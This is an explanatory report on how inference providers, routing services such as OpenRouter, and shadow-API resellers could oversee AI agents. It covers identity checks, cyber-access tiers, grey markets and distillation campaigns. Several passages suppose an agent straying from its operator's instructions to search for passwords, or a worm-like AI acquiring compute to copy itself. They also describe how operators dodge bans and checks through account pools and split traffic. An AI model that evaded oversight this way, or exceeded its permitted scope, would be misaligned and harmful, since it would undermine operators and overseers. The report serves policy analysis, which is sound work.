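# Model hosts, API resellers and routing services as points of oversight for AI agents

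## Who stands between an agent and its model, and what each party can see

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls tools and acts over many steps with little human input. A coding agent, for instance, reads a program's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if the tests fail. The agent program can usually run on a laptop, but the model is usually too large, so most capable agents use a model run by a company on specialised hardware. At each step, the agent sends text to the company over the internet, and the company charges for the answer.

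The company that hosts a model, and any business that passes requests on to it, stands between whoever deploys an agent and the model. Each could ask customers who they are, watch how they use the model and cut off the ones who cause harm. Governments have long given banks and airlines similar duties, and researchers have proposed extending them to AI. How well this can work for agents depends on what each company can see, which varies a good deal along the chain.

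### The parties

The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the account it uses. The *developer* is the company that trained the model. An *inference provider*, or host, runs a trained model (a process called inference) on its own or rented hardware and answers requests for a fee. The developer and host are often the same company. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and sells access to it. But a model can also have several hosts. The home page of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, lists one Claude model as available from Anthropic, Google and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's model-access service.

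Google and Amazon are *cloud platforms*, companies that rent out computing. A cloud platform that sells answers from a model is an inference provider like any other, but it has much less access to the text if it rents bare machines to another company that provides inference.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download and run. These open-weight models are available on *model hubs*, sites for publishing and downloading weights. The best known is Hugging Face. Any host can then offer the same model, and an operator with enough hardware can run it as a *local model* without going through a provider.

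A *routing service* is an openly run business that offers many providers' models through one interface. The customer asks for a particular model, and the service sends the request to one of the companies that host it, choosing by price, speed or quality as the customer specifies (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). A *reseller* buys model access and sells it on under its own accounts, with or without the provider's permission. Some resellers offer a *shadow API*, an access point that does not disclose where its access comes from and gets around the provider's regional limits. All of these businesses count as *intermediaries* when they stand between an operator and a model.

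### How large the market is

In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026), which calls itself the first and largest model marketplace, reported that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and hosts bill by the token. In *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, Asplund (2026) had put the figure at 3 trillion a day in June and estimated that the shift from chatbots to agents drives about seven times more inference.

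OpenRouter's revenue is still small relative to the traffic it handles. Asplund estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $19 million at the end of 2025 to $50 million in March 2026. By August it had reached $140 million, according to *两个“AI角斗场”加起来卖出1500亿天价，巨头图什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Most of what customers pay goes on to the hosts. In May 2025 OpenRouter kept about $5 million of $100 million, by Asplund's figures. If it still kept 5% in August, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it, though that share may well have changed.

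In the same August announcement, OpenRouter said it had agreed to sell itself to Stripe, the payments company. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, noted that investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier. Stripe disclosed no price, and Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites press reports of prices from $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion. OpenRouter gave as one reason for the sale that it considers Stripe the best at managing fraud and abuse, which it expects to become harder for AI companies to deal with. The deal would also put the payment records and request traffic of many agent operators under one owner, though Stripe may not combine them.

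Routing is consolidating, but hosting is more scattered. Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million public models and 13 million users according to 虎嗅网, used to run its own router for requests to hosted models. On 16 November 2026 it switched its language-model traffic to OpenRouter's router, as Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*. More than 80 hosting providers sit behind that router. People can also become intermediaries without a large company's permission by running open-source router software, the most popular of which has tens of thousands of installations.

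None of these figures gives OpenRouter's share of all agent traffic, because they exclude operators who call Anthropic or Google directly.

### One request, there and back

Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to fix code that no longer compiles. The agent program on the operator's machine assembles a request containing standing instructions, the operator's sentence, some of the project's files and a list of tools the model may call, such as one that runs shell commands. The program sends the request to a routing service, along with a key that the service issued when the operator signed up.

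Encryption protects the request only as far as the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router then decrypts the request, checks the key, chooses a provider and picks one account from a pool it holds with that provider. It attaches that account's credential, opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the text. When the answer streams back, the router relays it and records the number of tokens for the bill. By design, the whole exchange is readable inside the router during this process, including any passwords it contains. The agent cannot tell whether the router has returned the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

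In this case the answer contains a tool call, a structured instruction to run `npm install lodash`, which downloads a common JavaScript library. The agent program, not the provider, runs the command on the operator's machine and with the operator's authority. It then puts the command's output into a new request, usually together with the earlier conversation, because the model retains nothing between calls. A long task can repeat this cycle dozens of times, and the router may send successive requests to different hosts if one is slow or fails, although some routers keep a session on one host when possible.

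The table shows what each party can read. "Yes" means the company has the text in readable form at some point, whether or not anyone looks at it.

| Party | Prompts and answers | Tool calls and their reported results | Account | Payment details | Network address | Neighbouring sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Routing service | Yes | Yes | Operator's | Operator's | Operator's | All that the operator sends through it, to any host |
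| Reseller | Yes | Yes | Its customer's | Its customer's | Its customer's | All that the customer sends through it |
| Inference provider, called directly | Yes | Yes | Operator's | Operator's | Operator's | All under that account, on its own service |
| Inference provider behind a router or reseller | Yes | Yes | The intermediary's | The intermediary's | The intermediary's | Those that reach it, mixed with other customers' |
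| Cloud platform renting machines to a provider | Only by looking into the provider's code or data | As for prompts | The provider's | The provider's | Incoming connections | Total load |
| Developer, when another company hosts the model | No, unless a contract allows it | As for prompts | No | No | No | No |
| Model hub, for a downloaded model | No | No | The downloader's, if logged in | Usually none | The downloader's | Other downloads |

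The two rows for inference providers differ more than any others. A host that an operator calls directly can connect the text to an account, a payment card and earlier sessions. If the operator goes through a router, the host receives the same text but sees the router as its customer. It can still read a dangerous request, but it can't tell who sent it or what else that person has been doing unless the router passes on a label that distinguishes its customers. The router has that information, but it may also know little about its customers. For example, OpenRouter's home page invites new customers to sign up with a Google account, a GitHub account or MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet.

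A network address is weak evidence too. It belongs to whatever machine made the connection, which may be a rented server in another country.

A host may also see text without storing it. Many hosts offer *zero data retention*, a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving the request. A host that keeps this promise can scan text as it passes, but it cannot check a week later what an agent did. Customers often have good reasons to want this, such as protecting medical records or trade secrets, but it also suits those with something to hide.

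The parties in the chain may not know how long it is. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) seeded two million prompts with canaries, distinctive signals that reveal someone has read the text if they later appear elsewhere. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (anoni.net community, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the affair, reports one result: requests sent through aggregators often pass through more than one forwarding layer before they reach the machine that runs the model, and every layer can read the full prompt and answer. The routing company at the front may not know about the layers behind it. After Moore's findings, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced technical checks of network paths to find hosts that might be forwarding requests to third parties. OpenRouter's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies'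 terms, disclaims control over how models handle what customers send.

### What none of them sees

No intermediary sees the agent's actions in the world. The provider in the example knows that its model returned an instruction to install a package, but not whether the agent program carried it out, on whose machine, or with what effect. The agent program reports the result to the provider in the next round, but a dishonest operator can replace the real output with anything.

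A router or host does see an action directly when it runs the tool itself, as some do with web search. But the operator typically runs the tools that do the most damage if misused, such as a shell, a mailbox or a payment account.

The provider also cannot see what the operator does to the text before sending it. An operator can remove names, describe a hospital's network as a training exercise, or give the model one harmless-looking piece of a larger task while a local model handles the rest. The provider then reads every word it receives and still misunderstands what the agent is doing. Better monitoring software would not remove this limit, because it would still have only the operator's version to analyze.

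### Why regulators look here, and the four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes an influential argument for regulating AI through intermediaries. It starts from the premise that governments depend largely on what AI companies choose to report. Other industries use intermediaries to get round this problem. Airlines and financial institutions both keep records and verify customers' identities; airlines also refuse boarding, and financial institutions act against illicit flows of money. The paper considers companies that rent out large-scale computing well suited to a similar role, because each serves many AI firms, already collects usage data for billing and can cut off a customer's access.

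Four roles have been proposed for compute providers. As a *securer*, the provider protects model weights and confidential data from theft. As a *record keeper*, it keeps records of who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As a *verifier*, it carries out checks, such as confirming a customer's identity (know-your-customer) and whether the workload matches what the customer declared. As an *enforcer*, it refuses, slows or withdraws service when a customer breaks the law or the provider's terms.

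Heim and colleagues judged some of these roles more feasible than others. Keeping records and cutting off accounts were highly feasible because providers already do both. Providers could probably also distinguish a large training run from large-scale inference, and estimate how much computing it used, without reading anything confidential. They could not check finer details, such as what data went into training, or shut down one particular misbehaving model without directly seeing the customer's code or data.

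The scheme concerns very large customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Heim and colleagues explicitly exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they note that the same capacities could help regulate those services. Inference providers and routing services fall into this excluded group. Applying the four roles to agents therefore extends the proposal, and parts of it would work differently.

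Compute providers and inference providers differ most in what they can verify. A compute provider sees one enormous job and cannot look inside it. An inference provider receives the text itself, so it can read the detail that Heim and colleagues thought was out of reach. It also knows which model it is running and can withdraw it. However, it can't rely on size as a filter. A threshold on computing power picks out a handful of companies, whereas a harmful agent may spend only a few dollars and have the same usage volume as a hobbyist. To catch such an agent, a regulator has to accept some scrutiny of millions of ordinary customers, so the privacy argument for the original scheme, which relied on its focus on a few large firms, no longer holds.

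Hosts also have less time to act. A frontier training run occupies a data centre for weeks or months, long enough for a provider to question a customer or call a regulator, whereas a host answers an agent's request in seconds. At the volumes above, software has to make nearly every decision, and people can review only a small fraction of the traffic.

Record keeping stays easy as long as the records cover only accounts and quantities. Once they include the text itself, they hold other people's secrets, and the securer must protect them as well as the model weights. Enforcement is still easy to carry out, but operators can avoid it more easily. Heim and colleagues already worried about developers who split a training run among several providers to stay under a threshold. An agent's operator can switch providers by changing one address in the settings, as Xie and colleagues point out, and routers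 are sold partly on this convenience.

### Three problems that look alike from the outside

Go back to the coding agent, and suppose that while fixing the build it runs a command that searches the disk for stored passwords. The operator may be malicious: the machine belongs to somebody else, and the failing build is a cover story. The operator may be careless, having given the agent a machine full of live passwords and told it to do whatever was necessary. Or the agent may have departed from its operator's wishes, and gone looking for passwords although the operator told it to stay inside the project folder. The provider receives rather similar text in all three cases. (A dishonest router could also have inserted the command after the answer left the provider, in which case the provider's own records would show nothing unusual.)

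A malicious operator may give the intermediary a false name, a false purpose and false tool results, and after a ban will try another account, another host or a local model. Identity checks and account closures are aimed at such operators, and their effectiveness depends mostly on how hard it is to come back.

Carelessness calls for a much milder response. A careless operator gave a real name, pays with a real card and would probably be glad to hear that something is wrong. A warning, a spending cap or a pause before risky tool calls may be enough, and closing the account would punish someone who only needed to be told about the problem. Knowing the customer's identity helps mainly because it provides a way to contact them.

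When the agent itself departs from its operator's wishes, checking the customer's identity achieves almost nothing, because the customer is honest and may be the victim. The provider, however, is unusually well placed to notice the problem. It has both the operator's instructions and the model's tool calls, and can compare them without having to suspect the operator of doctoring either. It can also intervene, because the agent needs a new response for every step. If the provider stops responding, the agent stops, unless it can call another model. Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to be able to disable an AI system that behaved like a computer worm, but concluded that providers could not do this without reading the customer's data. An inference provider already has most of that data. But it is often also the developer of the misbehaving model, so it understands the fault best and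 has some reason to play it down.

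## Checking who the customer is

An identity check can make it harder for a banned operator to come back under another name. Banks call such checks know-your-customer, or KYC. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity of AI agents, points out that US rules require banks to have procedures that give them a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity.

AI companies have borrowed parts of this process. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use and found account identification in use at all four large vendors it examined, though it describes this as "not full regulatory KYC".

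### The steps of a check

A check begins with what customers say about themselves. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) listed the details to collect from companies: proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, tax number, and the birth date, nationality and home address of key people. Providing these takes an honest company some staff time, and the provider loses a few customers who don't bother. Collecting the details without verifying them catches almost nobody, because anyone can type a false name.

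The provider, or a specialist company it hires, then checks whether the details are true. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals provide a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and a company called Persona processes them. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also includes possible checks against official business or tax records. Verification stops invented names and makes bulk registration much harder, but it doesn't stop someone who pays a stranger to complete the check. Honest people also fail when their photos are blurred or their documents have expired, and some need help from staff.

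OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This may be the most useful rule against repeat offenders, because a banned operator has to find another person willing to verify, which is harder than getting another email address.

If the customer is a company, a registration number proves that the company exists but not who controls it. Banks therefore look for the *beneficial owner*, which US rules define as anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. Identifying the owner can expose a banned or sanctioned person behind a newly formed firm, but it takes a lot of work when ownership runs through several companies in several countries. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due in January 2024, requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, would make the work easier, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed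 in the US. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of what a business must supply, and neither list mentions owners, though OpenAI may ask for further documents.

Software can screen customers against sanctions lists at low cost, although a person has to sort out the false matches that common names produce. Egan and Heim name the US list of blocked persons and the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular organisations. Screening catches listed people who use their real names, but most people who might misuse an agent are probably not on any list.

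The provider next assigns the customer to a risk tier, which determines how much more to ask. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as unclear funding and strong ties to a country of concern. Tiers save money because most customers skip the expensive steps, but a criminal who looks like a hobbyist skips them too.

Finally, the provider reviews customers again after they sign up. This can catch accounts that passed the first check honestly but later changed hands, either because the company got a new owner or because someone sold the account. The provider has to keep paying for these reviews for as long as the account exists.

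Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. These figures include monitoring and reporting as well as identity checks, so they are a poor guide to what AI companies would pay, but they show that a full system can become very expensive.

### A scheme designed for very large customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require checks only on customers buying enough computing to train a frontier model. This would keep costs down because very few customers would be checked. They suggested starting at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers can work out how much computing a customer has bought from the chip-hours they bill.

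Under the scheme, a provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to complete the check or lose access. The provider would ask what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers matching a government-defined high-risk profile to a new unit in the Department of Commerce. The government could order the provider to stop serving a customer who broke the rules.

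This is a sensible design for its purpose. Customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team anyway, and the check adds almost nothing to their bill. Officials could investigate some of these customers individually because there would be so few. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to fall far above or far below the threshold, leaving few borderline cases.

The scheme leaves out the use of finished models, and it fits that use less well. Checks on training deal with large, identifiable customers running long jobs, as Ansari observes, while checks on model use must handle huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. The number of requests is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a provider can check an account once and then identify every later request by the account's key.

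The number of small accounts is a bigger problem. At OpenRouter's 2025 margin, a customer who spent $100 earned it about $5, so a $1 check would use up a fifth of that. A company that hosts its own model may keep more, but it still can't spend as much checking a $100 customer as a cloud provider can spend checking a $50 million one.

Thresholds are also easier to avoid for agents than for training runs. When US banks had to report daily transactions above $10,000, people split their money across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Splitting a training run this way is technically awkward because the chips need fast connections to each other, but an agent can easily make one call from one account and the next from another.

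Providers could look for such customers by comparing records, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. For model access, this would work well only if both companies had verified their customers, because matching email addresses would miss anyone who gave each company a different one.

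They also suggest light checks for everyone who rents cloud infrastructure and full due diligence for the riskiest use. This approach is easier to apply to model providers, who can base the level of checking on what a model can do instead of how much computing the customer buys.

### When to ask

Intermediaries can first check a customer at sign-up, but they currently ask for little. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, updated in August 2026, a new customer may have to give an email address or other contact information, must be at least 18 and must buy at least $5 of credit. Customers can pay by credit card, Alipay or USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, according to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*. OpenRouter can demand more information to confirm that a customer complies with a particular model's terms, and can suspend those who don't supply it. It tries to tell hosts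 which country a request comes from, but warns that it can't always get this right.

Venice, a smaller host, lets customers buy access without an account. They sign a message with a cryptocurrency wallet, deposit USDC and start sending requests.

Easy sign-up attracts automated fraud. Okta, which sells login software, counted more than 105,000 bot attempts to register with one AI video company from 251 network addresses. It recommends requiring new customers to create a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, and reports that it has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound for mass registration. A passkey shows that someone has a device, which makes a thousand fake accounts expensive but, as Okta acknowledges, hardly inconveniences a person who needs only one.

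A provider can instead wait to check a customer's identity until they have spent a certain amount. OpenAI already caps how much credit an account can hold according to its usage and payment history. Caps like this limit what a new account can do before the provider knows much about it. But identity checks triggered by spending mostly apply to established businesses and miss harmful agents that cost little to run.

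Anthropic and OpenAI require their most demanding checks for access to stronger capabilities. OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for access to advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. OpenAI may now require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain models and features. Customers who fail keep the access they already have. Okta reports that Anthropic began checking some accounts in April 2026.

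The strictest checks concern cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A model that refuses to write code exploiting software flaws also hinders people whose job is to test for them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax some refusals for customers they have approved. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, and the help pages for OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak.

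| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | What the provider asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification and a description of the work; organisations must also confirm basic account security |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Stronger security controls, staff background checks and evidence of professional testing work |
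| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Red Team requirements, stricter device controls and authority to test such systems; the US government helps review applications |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Individuals and organisations | Individuals need a paid plan, an ID check and a hardware security key; organisations may have to describe their security work |
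| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on stronger models, and access to specialised cyber models | Organisations | Details of the organisation, its security capabilities and its planned work |

These programmes collect information about a customer's profession as well as identity, which makes them more informative than a passport check, which can't show whether someone has permission to attack a bank's network. For Red Team Access, Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but Anthropic would find this hard to verify for every test.

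Thorough checks take time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Checks can also go wrong, as when OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and had to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It told the affected users to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra identification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

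The last possible trigger is suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks existing users for government ID and allows no exceptions. Anthropic includes "routine platform integrity checks" among its reasons for asking, and its commercial terms require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of its services. Hosts on OpenRouter can report abusive accounts to it, and a report could prompt a similar request.

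Checking only suspicious accounts spares nearly all customers, but an agent may have done its damage before the check happens. This approach also depends on the provider noticing something suspicious. A malicious operator will often abandon the account and open another, so the check works better when new accounts can't do much until they pass one.

Capability and behaviour therefore look like the better triggers for full identity checks on agent operators, with modest limits on new accounts in the meantime. But the capability trigger works only while customers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere without a check.

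### When an agent holds the key or the money

Identity checks apply to accounts, but an agent usually needs only the account's API key, and anyone who copies the key can use the account. When OpenAI launched organisation verification, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organisations but not their individual users. A company may have hundreds of employees and agents using one verified account, including some agents that nobody remembers setting up.

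Providers are trying to close this gap for their most sensitive models. Anthropic's Defense Access currently requires keys to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow these keys at all. Red Team and Specialized Access already require customers to turn off keys in Anthropic's developer console. Anthropic recommends that programs prove their identity to the provider and receive short-lived credentials. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied the key would also need to send traffic through the customer's network.

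OpenAI also gives approved customers a financial reason to be careful. If someone uses their access credentials in breach of the programme's terms, most customers must cover any resulting third-party claims, without the usual limit on liability.

None of this helps when the agent opens its own account or needs no account. *Giving an Agent a Wallet and a Budget* (Aquino, 2026) shows developers how to give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet from which it can pay Venice for model access. The agent signs each request with the wallet's private key, and Venice says this works "without an account existing anywhere". Another Venice guide explains how an agent can generate its own API key and fund it with cryptocurrency.

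There are legitimate reasons to let an agent pay from a wallet. A wallet holding five dollars limits the damage from a bug or a stolen credential, whereas an ordinary key might allow much more spending. But Venice learns only that the sender controls a particular wallet. If Venice blocks that wallet, an agent can create a new one in seconds for free. The funds may be traceable to an exchange that did check its customer, but Venice hasn't made that check itself.

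Agents can have budgets without being anonymous. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced wallets that let an account holder give each agent a separate allowance to spend on services by itself. If the provider can learn who holds the main account, this keeps most of the convenience of agents paying for themselves and leaves a person or company answerable for them.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim anticipated a worm-like AI model that tries to acquire computing so that it can copy itself. They proposed making sure that whoever obtains computing is a legitimate legal entity. *How to Count AIs* goes further and proposes a new form of legal entity, the "A-corp", through which agents could do business. An agent would present a signed credential, and a bank or other company would check it much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. According to the paper, each check should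 take 100 to 300 milliseconds, fast enough to do at the start of an agent's session. The infrastructure to issue and check the credentials does not exist yet, so for now hosts that want an accountable customer have to insist on a verified person or company.

Even perfect identification wouldn't stop an honest customer's agent from misbehaving. Approved access can make this worse, because it relaxes the safeguards for the agent as well as for its operator. If a security tester's agent strays from the network it has permission to attack, the model may refuse less often than it would for an unapproved customer. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to control outbound network connections, which can limit where the agent goes. Anthropic also generally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

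### Objections

TechRadar reported that Anthropic's announcement of ID checks worried some users about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that it does not train models on identity data, and that Persona holds the ID images and selfies. This addresses the worry about the ID itself, but the user's real name is still linked to everything the account has asked a model, which may matter far more to a journalist or dissident. The better response is to leave ordinary use open to people who haven't shown ID, as both companies largely do now.

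Identity checks also exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital IDs and temporary paper ones, so someone waiting for a replacement card may have nothing to show. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, which helps some migrants, but only from countries on its list. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes being locked out after the name on a Taiwanese ID, written in Chinese, did not match an English-language account, and being unable to try again with a passport. Participants in another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, could not tell whether a Russian ID would work and suggested trying it. These individual complaints don't show how often verification fails, but any failure is harder to fix because OpenAI doesn't let staff override a result.

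People who fail these checks can usually keep using the general models, so excluding them is tolerable while the checks cover only a few specialised abilities. Exclusion becomes more serious as more uses of the strongest models require approval. Independent researchers already can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access as individuals, whatever their record. Anthropic does let small testing firms qualify without a major accreditation if they have been registered for a year, have two certified testers and can show recent work.

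Small hosts have a different complaint. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to apply to large companies that could afford it, but a host with a few staff and thin margins would find the same duties much harder. It could hire a verification company, or a routing service could check each customer once for all its hosts. The second option seems more efficient, since many hosts already use OpenRouter, but OpenRouter would have to ask customers for much more than an email address and tell each host which customers it had verified. Exempting small hosts would be simpler, but people who wanted to avoid checks would then know which hosts to use, at least if those hosts served capable models.

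The remaining objection is that identity checks create collections of passport and face images that criminals could steal. Using a specialist verification company reduces the number of copies, and a specialist can probably protect them better than dozens of small hosts could. But it also concentrates the risk. According to the Taiwanese developer's post, OpenAI uses Persona too, so a single breach might expose customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Deleting images soon after a check would reduce the damage, but Anthropic sometimes consults the records when someone appeals, and a provider that had already deleted them might have to ask that person for the documents again.

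## Keeping oversight intact through resellers

Suppose a provider checks the passport of everyone who opens an account, and one account holder resells access to 5,000 customers. The provider has still checked almost none of its users, because the customers' requests all reach it under the reseller's name.

Most measures a provider can take against misuse apply to an account, so nearly all of them work less well when a reseller's customers share one. A warning goes to the reseller, and a spending cap covers all the customers together. If one of a reseller's 5,000 customers has an agent attacking a hospital, closing the account also stops the agents of the other 4,999, and the attacker can move to another reseller.

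The reseller can tell its customers apart because it bills them. Some resellers have a public name and a contract with the provider, so the provider has someone to ask about a customer. Shadow APIs usually have no public name and no contract with the provider.

### Who sells shadow APIs

The most detailed evidence on these services comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit led by the CISPA research centre in Germany. The audit excluded services such as OpenRouter that disclose their hosts.

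Zhang and colleagues started with the 2,113 papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 that had published code. Ninety-two of those projects used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same API addresses, added any new services they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. They identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted. This method only finds services that researchers leave visible in public code, so the whole market is probably much larger.

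Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a Chinese internet registration, and another disclosed a company. Eleven used open-source router software, and buyers usually paid a private person through Alipay or WeChat. One service drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled the origin of some as undisclosed, so even the seller may not know whose account a request uses.

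Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services between September and December 2025, buying eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints. To identify the model behind each endpoint, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 endpoints resembled a different model from the one on sale. Three more resembled the right model only loosely.

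| Model on sale | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Loose match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Loose match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another DeepSeek-V3 version | Loose match | Gemma-2-9B |
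| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Among the failures, four endpoints resembled small open-weight models that cost very little to run, which looks like cheating. Another four resembled a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. That is harder to explain as cheating, and some of those results may be errors in the method. When Zhang and colleagues tried fingerprinting on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

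Passing the test didn't guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but it scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers cut back the model's reasoning to save money. They don't extend these results to the 14 services they didn't test.

When a reseller substitutes another model, the named provider never sees the request. OpenAI can't monitor a "GPT-5" agent that really runs on a small Chinese model, and the operator may have given that model access to a shell, assuming that OpenAI's safeguards applied. Investigators might also have nobody to ask for logs if an anonymous seller has closed. Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their work.

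### The grey market in China

Chinese developers call these services transfer stations. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in May 2026, drawing partly on informal conversations with users. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but developers there can buy access from a transfer station for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Sellers advertise openly, and public lists rank them by price and reliability. The trade breaks Chinese rules as well, because AI services there have to register, but small sellers mostly escape punishment.

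Few sellers run the whole business themselves. Some people supply accounts, and others supply phone numbers, payment cards or recruits willing to pass an identity check. The transfer station pools the accounts and sells access, sometimes to smaller resellers. When a provider closes some of the accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a new proxy can be running within hours.

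Sellers keep prices low by exploiting free trial credit and discounts, and by splitting flat-rate subscriptions between several people. Some use accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many. They may also sell their customers' text, which is useful for training other models because a coding agent's requests contain real engineering problems and the model's worked solutions. Some Chinese developers claim that most of the profit comes from selling this text, but Qian could not verify that sellers do so systematically.

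English-language sellers seem to be smaller. Okta found two whose websites exposed their user numbers, 881 on one and fewer than 1,000 on the other. The first told customers that it pooled accounts holding free cloud credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price.

Most buyers have no harmful purpose. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and an article in Lawfare also attributes the market's income to a wide range of users, not only AI companies. But Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly reach a model by the same route as a student who wants cheaper help with code, though without citing a case of this happening. A seller that doesn't ask who its customers are wouldn't know which of them it was serving, and the student's payments help keep the route open.

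### Distillation through resellers

Chinese AI developers have bought through this market too, according to US companies. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

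Anthropic reported that such labs get access through commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic bans.

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a coding agent making 50 requests per long task would reach in 13 or 14 tasks. A lifetime limit low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would therefore stop a lot of ordinary programmers. The organisers could also get around it by adding accounts, since halving the limit only doubles the number they need. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate is unknown, but even over a single month, 670 exchanges is only about 22 a day, which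 would look like light use.

However, the number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each, and a limit might have caught some of those accounts.

Limits are also more effective when accounts are expensive. Qian mentions that iris scans for a different identity system sold for under $30 on the black market. If a verified account cost $30, 24,000 of them would cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange. A company training a frontier model could easily pay that, but a reseller offering students a 90% discount might not be able to. Identity checks combined with limits would therefore probably hurt the retail trade more than the labs.

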